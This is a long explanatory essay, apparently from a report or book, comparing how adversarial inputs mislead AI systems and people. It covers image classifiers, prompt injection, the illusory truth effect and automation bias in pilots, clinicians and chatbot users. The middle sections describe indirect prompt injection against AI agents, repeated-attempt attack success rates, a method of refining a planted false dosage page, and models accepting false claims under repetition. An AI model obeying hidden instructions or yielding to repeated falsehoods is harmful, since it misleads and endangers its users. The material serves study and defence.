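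Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. The network had labelled a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. Volcano is an easy guess when the alternatives are random, because few other things on the list are orange and curved. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have the same feature. Across ten pictures with alternatives chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A control group given random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time. Agreement also depended on which fooling image represented a category, and it fell below chance when the images were chosen as poor examples.

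The two sets of results are compatible. People notice colours and shapes in the pictures and rule out labels that don't fit, which gets them above chance on an easy test. But these clues don't lead them to the network's specific answer. The test with plausible alternatives is more relevant to predicting what a classifier will get wrong, and people do badly on it.

### The gap in 2026

Developers can make classifiers more robust through adversarial training, which adds perturbed pictures with the right labels to the training data. This works up to a point. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four networks trained this way. The most robust got 79.7% of ordinary pictures right and 62.3% under a strong attack with ε = 4, so the attack reduced its correct answers by more than a fifth.

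Reznik and colleagues tested whether such networks also classify pictures the way people do. They searched for pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion", for instance, and the other "golden retriever". They used an image generator to keep the pictures fairly natural. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures in total. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the networks predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about what chance would give.

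The design makes some of this inevitable. If two networks disagree about every picture in a set, they can't both match people, and their scores must average 50%. But in the experiment, none of the four did clearly better than the others. A fairer figure comes from 17 robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same pictures. So resistance to small perturbations brings a network only part of the way to human judgement.

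Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric reason why the problem has lasted so long. They consider all the pictures that a network labels as one class, such as cats, with more than 90% confidence. They estimate the dimension of this set, which is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary and stay in the set. In one test, each picture was made up of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of a single class varied in about 10 to 20 independent ways, depending on the method. By one of these methods, the network's set varied in about 3,060 ways, so it extended in nearly every possible direction.

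A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every point. Near any picture of a dog is a region that the network classifies as "cat", and a small change δ is enough to reach it. In a simplified mathematical model, Salvatore and colleagues found that the squared distance from a random picture to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set gains dimensions. Among the 18 networks they compared, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. But even the most robust networks had sets whose dimension was very far from that of photographs. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, had the same problem. Its set for "a photo of a bedroom" was about as large as its set for a string of random letters.

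The estimate for humans in this comparison is probably too low. Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs, but people also recognise cats in sketches and grainy pictures, so the set of all images a person would accept as a cat must have more dimensions than the set of photographs. However, the networks' sets include plain noise that no person would call a cat, and attackers use this difference.

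### Hidden instructions and phishing

An attacker can mislead a language model just by writing instructions for it to read. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as reading someone's email, browsing the web or editing code. The model receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. If someone hides an instruction in a web page or document, the model may follow it as though the user had given it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

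Phishing works on people in a similar way. It is a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access or information. A message that appears to come from a bank or a manager tricks the recipient into handing over a password or paying a false invoice. In both cases the recipient treats words from one source as if they came from another. A person can often check a message by other means, such as calling the manager, but an AI agent may have only the text in front of it unless its developer has built in other safeguards.

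Many studies have now measured how often crafted inputs mislead models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

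These rates depend heavily on the test. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 4.5, reported that attacks on the model succeeded 8.0% of the time when it controlled a web browser without safeguards, and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Anthropic's attacking program tried and combined many techniques. For the same model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a rate of 4.7% for a single very strong attack in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Comparing different models is even harder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan's results for other developers' models need to be interpreted with care, because its attacking program learned its methods on Claude models.

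An attacker can also try again. In the test that The Decoder describes, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% after ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after a hundred.

The actual rate after a hundred attempts is much lower, which suggests that some attacks nearly always fail while others succeed fairly easily. Repeated attempts help the attacker a lot, but the benefit is limited.

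An attack's chance of success also depends on the setting in which the model works. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

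Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent processed. Much of this evidence comes from developers testing their own products, and attackers will adapt to new defences.

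These percentages are not directly comparable with the click rates that companies get when they send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Companies usually send each employee one standard message, while researchers testing models search for a message that works. A matching test on people would need to approach the same employee a hundred times with different wording, and the employee would have to forget each attempt before the next. The measurements therefore show that models are vulnerable, but not that they are easier to mislead than employees.

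The biggest practical difference between people and models is that a model usually starts a new session with no memory of the last attack, so the attacker can keep trying unless the company running the system notices the pattern. Someone who receives a second odd email from the "bank" may become suspicious and tell a colleague. An attack that works on one copy of a system can also work on every other copy. Attacks are easy to generate, since OpenAI and Gray Swan both use programs to write them. An attacker may be able to practise privately on a downloadable model, but the resulting attacks don't always work on other models. The competition's organisers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a family of downloadable models, and on none of the closed models.

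Defenders have some of the same advantages. When Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the attack success rate in the browser test from 8.0% to 1.4%, the company could give every user the improvement in one update, whereas an employer has to teach each member of staff to recognise phishing.

### Repeating a falsehood

A crafted input can mislead people without hiding anything, because people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the first experiment, from 1977, students rated 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to the statements that were repeated, whether true or false.

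Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found that repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies that tend to exaggerate the effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect varied widely between studies.

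A common explanation is ease of processing. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* describes how people take the feeling that a claim is easy to read or recall as a sign that it is true, even when it is easy only because they have seen it before. Neither knowing the facts nor being rewarded for accuracy reliably protects them. Ye and colleagues report that asking people to judge a claim's accuracy when they first see it can weaken the effect of repetition. They also report that one study eliminated the effect by labelling false claims "false", while the label "disputed" made little difference.

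In a 2026 *Scientific Reports* study, University of Arizona researchers tried something similar on language models. According to the Indian newspaper Financial Express, they wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated them up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of 100 sequences, it alternated between rejecting and accepting the same claim. Of the seven models tested, GPT-3.5 affirmed the largest share of false statements under repetition, at 12.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the smallest, at about 0.08%.

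All seven models are old, and GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so the highest figure is weak evidence about current systems, though the pattern behind it may last longer. Kelley adds in *Study*, the university's own news report, that all seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, where they presumably had less training text contradicting the false claim.

Repetition probably affects language models through a different mechanism than it does people. A model produces each answer from the whole conversation so far, so fifty repetitions become part of its input. Developers have also trained these models to be helpful, which can lead them to agree with users too readily. Starting a new conversation removes the repetitions from the model's input, whereas people can't clear their memory this way. When the researchers showed the models the false answers again in a new conversation, four of the seven corrected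 every one.

The two bodies of research also use different kinds of falsehood. Most experiments on people use statements that participants can't easily judge, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. On claims as implausible as a square having five sides, GPT-3.5 was susceptible to a kind of pressure that most people would probably resist.

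Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, made a closer comparison by copying the design used with people. They had four small models act as social media users and read five feeds of four posts each, with one statement appearing in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The researchers included the last three ratings because a model might give higher scores to anything familiar without treating it as truer.

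Each model behaved differently. Like people, Gemma-3-4b raised only its truth ratings for repeated statements. Qwen2.5-7B raised all its ratings. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements as slightly truer but lowered its other ratings, and repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. The effect appears in people aged 5 to 80. In models, it seems to depend on how the developer trained them, so results for one model don't necessarily apply to others.

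Argument has a stronger effect than repetition alone. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 27.32% after a partner argued for wrong answers over several turns. A model that never changed its answer would avoid this, but it would also ignore users who were right. For this reason, *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong when a clinician disagrees with a model's diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues made the same distinction when measuring how physicians responded to a model.

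Machines can also produce the kind of repetition that influences people. Disinformation campaigns often post the same message word for word, which makes the copying easy to spot. In *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information*, researchers had a language model reword such messages from recent American campaigns. The new versions kept the original meaning but could pass for the views of many separate people.

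### When the user trusts a misled system

A single false source can mislead both an AI system and the person using it. Suppose someone publishes a web page with a false dose for a children's medicine and an invented clinical trial to support it. A parent asks an AI assistant about the medicine, and the assistant reads the page and repeats the dose. The parent believes it without ever seeing the page.

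*The Facade of Truth* (2026) gave language models fabricated evidence for false claims. In one case, the evidence raised GPT-5's belief in the falsehood and changed the advice it then gave. Fabricated evidence also did harm in tests using 250 pieces of real misinformation that GPT-4.1 could identify as false. So a model that recognises a false claim when it appears alone may still accept it when it comes with convincing evidence, as people often do.

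PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment in which some people talked with a chatbot that slipped false details into the conversation. They formed more false memories than people in the other conditions and became less confident in their accurate memories. The experiment tested memory only straight afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The conversational format may itself make an answer seem more credible. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, compared it with the format of an online encyclopedia and found that people judged information more credible when it seemed to come from a conversation.

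Neither line of research follows a crafted input from the document, through the model, to what a person then does, so multiplying a success rate from one by an acceptance rate from the other would be a guess. There is still good reason to think the combination is worse than either half suggests, because a false page raises the error rate for every question that leads the assistant to it and can also lower the share of errors that someone catches. A parent who read the page directly might notice an unfamiliar site or a strange claim about the trial. The assistant's answer can leave out those clues and have the same tone as its correct answers.

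An attacker who plants a false page also doesn't need to know who the users are, whereas a phisher has to reach each victim with a message that suits them. The page can go on misleading assistants for as long as it stays online and they keep reading it. The attacker could ask an assistant the question, see whether the false dose appeared, and revise the text until it did.

Users can protect themselves to some extent by opening the source, which lets them check whether the answer misreports the page. If the page itself is wrong, the parent would need a second, independent source, such as the package leaflet or a pharmacist. Opening the page also won't reveal an instruction hidden in text that a person can't see on the screen.

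## How people come to accept wrong automated advice

A parent could find the right dose in the package leaflet, but whether they check probably depends on how well the assistant has done before. After a hundred answers without an obvious mistake, the parent seems to have little reason to look up the next one, and a wrong answer looks much like the others.

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied why pilots accept wrong automated advice. Their usual explanation is that people pay less attention when an aid is mostly right. They then see its answer before forming their own, don't look for evidence against it, and feel that they share responsibility for the result with the machine. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

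### Why a reliable aid lowers attention

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation increases the need for skilled human judgement. Qadir and Mumtaz summarise her reasoning in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026). Designers automate a task to remove human error, but they make errors of their own, so someone has to watch the system and step in when it fails. People are bad at passive watching, and they lose skills they no longer practise, including the ones they need to step in.

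Some evidence of this loss of skill comes from medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something other than AI use may explain the drop.

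Parasuraman and Manzey argue that people ration their attention, so they give less of it to a task that an aid handles well. This can be sensible. Suppose that a check takes half a minute and always finds any error, while acting on a wrong answer adds an hour of work. If a program is wrong once in 20 answers, each unchecked answer adds an average of 60 / 20 = 3 minutes of work, so checking saves time. If it is wrong once in 1,000, the average is 60 / 1,000 = 0.06 minutes, or less than four seconds, so checking wastes time.

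Checking matters much more when a wrong answer could kill a child, but people who get used to skipping it on harmless questions may also skip it on dangerous ones. Users rarely know the error rate. If a program gets 2% of its answers wrong, about 36% of users who check 50 answers (0.98⁵⁰) will find no mistakes and have what looks like a good reason to stop checking.

### A simulated flight with and without an aid

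The founding experiment on automation bias compared how people with and without an automated aid handled the same events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone.

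Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). This is the experiment's best evidence, because both groups faced the same events and only one had an aid to wait for. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the map or gauges on the same screen contradicted every one. This second result has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no instructions from it.

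Later accounts of these results differ. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same 41%, 3% and 65%, but Qadir and Mumtaz give 55% for omission errors and close to 100% for commission errors. Their commission figure resembles a result from professional pilots, so someone may have confused two experiments. Skitka's own discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but a miss rate of 41% means they noticed 59%.

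The students did better overall with the aid than without it, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 compared with 83.68. The averages show where the difference came from:

| | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, the students gained about 11 correct responses and lost about 6. If these rates held at other levels of reliability, the aid would have to fail on about 20% of events before the students did better without it. So people who say the experiment shows that automation makes performance worse are describing only the events on which the aid failed.

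The students also underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they estimated 81%. They still over-trusted it in practice, relying on it more than their own estimate justified. Warning users that software makes mistakes may not help much if they already believe it.

### Missing evidence in plain view

Professional pilots also act on false alerts. Aviation Today describes simulated flights, with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400, in which the crew alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots had heard beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

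People may accept wrong automated advice partly because they see what they expect to see. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, then asked them to describe their decisions. The pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Someone who gets a fire alert and expects other signs of fire may later be certain that they were there. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find out how carefully people checked.

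Some people follow wrong advice even after viewing all the information they need to reject it. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants did this, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". So a record of which pages a user opened can't show that the user took them in.

In their own prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the drug reference and believe it if the two disagreed. When the software raised a false alarm over a safe drug, the students still left the drug out in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without the software. Some students may have stopped looking once they thought they had found the problem, which would help explain why they missed so many of the real errors in the same cases.

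People can also follow the computer because they doubt themselves. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who hasn't been watching closely may assume that he has missed something, not that the equipment is faulty. With a reliable system, that is often the better guess. It was less justified for the students in the flight experiment, who knew that their gauges were never wrong.

### Whether responsibility feels shared

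People often work less hard in a group than alone. Skitka's report cites an experiment in which groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. She and her colleagues suggest that users may leave part of a job to a computer, as they would to another member of a group.

In the flight experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the students answered the questionnaire after flying, so those who had relied on the aid may simply have been describing what they did.

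Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the single students. This fits the idea that people relax when they share responsibility, but the second person also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which may have left little attention for the gauges.

Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when experimenters held pilots accountable for their performance. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this link only after the experiment, and it may not be causal, since conscientious pilots might both feel responsible and check more. Shared responsibility has the weakest support of the four parts of the usual account.

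### When the machine answers first

A number that someone sees before making an estimate tends to pull the estimate towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Researchers who study advice measure the pull as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, a program answers 60%, and the doctor settles on 50%. The weight the doctor gave the program's advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted its answer.

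*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's assessment of cancer risk. Moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, so a shift of about that size is not by itself evidence of bias. The problem arises when people give the usual weight to advice that is badly wrong. If a doctor correctly estimates a 40% risk and the program answers 80%, moving halfway gives 60%.

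Rosbach and colleagues studied how AI advice affected 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. Their performance improved overall. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

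The experiment doesn't show how much the order matters, because no group had to commit to a fresh answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first gives limited protection at best, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still often deferred to wrong answers.

### Asking a chatbot

Pilots get cockpit alerts whether or not they want them, but people choose to ask a chatbot. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do with a chatbot's answers. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

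In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to GPT-4o, then a widely used chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

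The 79.8% overstates the share of people whom the chatbot misled, because it includes some who would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with the chatbot got 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. The difference of 14.3 percentage points is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people opened it, accuracy on those questions fell by about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points. That is a large effect, but only about a third of the 79.8% figure.

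When the chatbot was set to be right, accuracy rose to 71.0%. It was right and wrong about equally often, so people with access to it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those working alone. Access helped overall because the chatbot's wrong answers did relatively little damage on questions that people often got wrong unaided. At these rates, the chatbot would have to be wrong on about 64% of questions before people did better without it. The corresponding figure in the flight experiment was 20%, mainly because a wrong aid does the most harm to people who would have done well alone, and the students there noticed almost everything when they had no aid.

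People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those working alone. In a later experiment that asked about confidence after each question, people were about as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. Higher confidence still went with a better chance of being correct, but someone who checks only the answers that feel doubtful will miss many of the chatbot's errors.

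Shaw and Nave argue that following a chatbot's wrong answers is a new phenomenon, which they call "cognitive surrender". On their account, automation bias refers to specific errors in using a tool, whereas someone who surrenders stops reasoning and treats the machine's answer as their own. That may happen, but their experiments recorded the answers people gave, not how much they thought first. Following a chatbot's wrong answer also fits the older definition of a commission error. The results are good evidence that automation bias occurs with chatbots, but much weaker evidence that people have begun to think in a new way.

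### How large the effect is

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that includes a combined analysis of medical studies. In that analysis, wrong advice from software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, not the share of doctors who followed the advice. If doctors working alone would be wrong in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

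The same calculation gives almost the same number for Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where wrong answers rose from 54.2% without the chatbot to 68.5% with a faulty one, a relative increase of about 26%. This agreement may be an accident, because a relative increase depends heavily on how often people are wrong unaided. In the prescribing experiment, faulty software increased missed errors by 58%. In the flight experiment, misses rose from 3% to 41%, more than a thirteenfold increase, although the absolute rise of 38 percentage points wasn't much larger than the 29 points in the prescribing experiment.

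Other researchers count only right answers that wrong advice overturned. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties, and the 7% among the pathology experts falls within that range. How low these rates are depends on which decisions are included in the total. In the dermatology experiment, wrong advice overturned a right answer in 3% of all decisions, but in about 35% of those where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The first percentage measures how much harm the tool did in that test, and the second measures how well physicians resisted wrong advice.

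Researchers planted the errors in nearly all these experiments, because real ones may be too rare to study in a short session. Participants who notice that a program is often wrong may become more suspicious of it than they would be in daily use. They may also take less care because they know that no patient depends on their decisions.

Sánchez also cautions in the review that the medical evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The evidence of benefit is better for some tasks. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading by two people. Screening staff can evidently find more cancers even with an imperfect system. But the trial measured the whole screening process, so these figures don't show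 how often staff accepted a wrong result.

### What makes people more or less likely to accept wrong advice

People can show a strong automation bias even when they have only one main task. Lyell and colleagues found this in students, contrary to what they describe as a common view that the bias occurs only when people do several things at once. With faulty software, the students missed 79.2% of the errors in simple cases, 79.3% when the experimenters interrupted them, and 75.0% in complex cases. If people rely on aids to save attention, they should rely on them most when they are busy, but these miss rates were already so high that extra workload had little room to raise them.

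Time pressure may make bad advice more harmful without making people accept it more often. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. People working without the chatbot got fewer questions right under the time limit, but those who consulted it followed wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The pathology experts also abandoned right answers no more often under time pressure, but they gave the AI's estimates more weight and made larger errors when it misled them.

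Lyell and colleagues suggest that automation bias appears in some single tasks and not in others because how hard an answer is to check may matter more than how busy someone is. This would help explain the appeal of a chatbot's answer, which takes seconds to read and may take much longer to verify. But in their own experiment, checking was easy and most students still missed the errors, so this explanation should not be relied on too much.

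Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. Among the pathologists, those with more experience and more confidence in their own judgement relied on the AI less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment on radiologists in which wrong AI results cut the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced readers from around 80% to about 22%, and that of very experienced readers from nearly 80% to 45%. Training in how AI works doesn't fully solve the problem either. Sánchez cites a trial in which physicians with such training were still misled.

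In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less, but the experiment didn't show that they were any better at resisting its wrong answers when they did.

Money and feedback had a clearer effect. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment combined payment and feedback, so it can't show which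 of them caused the improvement.

But these participants also did much better than the control group when working alone. They got 64.2% right alone and 45.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong, a loss of about 19 points. The control group got 42.4% and 30.7%, a loss of about 12 points. The unaided scores come from only one question per person, so the difference between the two losses is uncertain. Still, the figures give no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss from wrong answers.

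Feedback matters partly because people can use it to learn when to stop relying on a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

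The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so seeing more errors reduced reliance only slightly. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a bid of 27 cents implies an expected success rate of 27 / 50 = 54%, and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The success rate people had just seen fell much further, from 90% to 50%. Bids are an imperfect guide to beliefs, because some people dislike gambling and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The low bids also show that people don't always rely too much on AI.

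Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things seems harder to predict. The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Seeing the odd errors that worry Schneier and Sanders may therefore do little to make users more careful. The experiment also told participants which attempts had failed, help that most chatbot users don't get.

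## Whether a machine's mistake is followed more than a person's

Nearly all the pilots in the flight simulator shut down an engine after a false fire alert. They might have done the same if a colleague had wrongly reported a fire, but the experiment didn't test this. Much of the evidence on automation bias also lacks this comparison. It shows that people follow wrong advice from machines, but they also follow wrong advice from doctors, maps and each other.

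A machine's greater accuracy does less to reduce risk if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes than of a colleague's.

### The same advice under two labels

Researchers can test whether people follow a machine's mistake more than a person's by giving the same wrong advice to two groups chosen at random. They tell one group that it came from a machine and the other that it came from a person. Because the advice is identical, any difference beyond chance in how many people follow it comes from what they believe about the source.

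Suppose 20% of doctors would get a diagnosis wrong without advice. With wrong advice they believe came from a machine, 60% get it wrong, and with the same advice they believe came from a colleague, 55% do. Researchers who compared only the first two groups would find a rise of 40 percentage points and might attribute all of it to trust in machines. The third group shows that wrong advice adds 35 points even when doctors believe it came from a colleague, so the machine label adds only 5.

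Several well-known experiments have no group that was told the advice came from a person. Shaw and Nave's first experiment compared people who could consult a chatbot with people working alone. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists' accuracy fell steeply when the AI results were wrong, but, as Sánchez notes, every suggestion appeared to come from an AI product. Both experiments show that wrong advice does harm, but not whether it does more harm when it comes from a machine.

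### Chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran the test on 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician saw eight X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were accurate and two were wrong. Some physicians were told that the suggestions came from an AI system, and the rest were told that they came from an experienced radiologist.

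Physicians were much less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The gap was about 40 percentage points for radiologists and about 38 for the other physicians. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses.

That result doesn't rule out a modest difference. Given the margins of error in the published statistical model, the odds of a correct diagnosis could be up to about twice as high under one label as under the other. But the result shows no sign of the much greater deference to machines that some accounts of automation bias suggest.

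Responses differed far more between individual physicians than between the two labels. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected the wrong advice both times. Because each physician received wrong advice only twice, some will have ended up in these groups by chance, and some would have missed the diagnosis without any advice. Gaube and colleagues found nothing in the physicians' backgrounds that significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

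Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the disease was easy to overlook, in places such as the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. Physicians who didn't know to look there had little basis for rejecting the advice.

The radiologists also rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it about as often as when they thought it came from a person. Gaube and colleagues might have concluded that radiologists were wary of AI if they had only asked for opinions. People's stated opinions of a machine's advice are therefore weak evidence of whether they will follow it.

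The experiment's main limit is that people wrote all the advice, so it tests whether the words "AI system" make a human expert's suggestion more persuasive. Real AI systems may make stranger mistakes or explain them differently, and physicians might find those mistakes easier or harder to reject.

### Choosing a teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran a similar comparison to study government decisions. Participants in the Netherlands imagined that they sat on a school board with three new teachers and could keep only two. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. About half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that consultants had produced it.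 Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

The researchers made the two pieces of evidence conflict. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, and sometimes had the best. Dismissing that teacher therefore meant following the score over the written evaluations.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
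| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies were not statistically significant. Together the two samples were large enough to detect a difference of about 5 percentage points, so a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. In the third study, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

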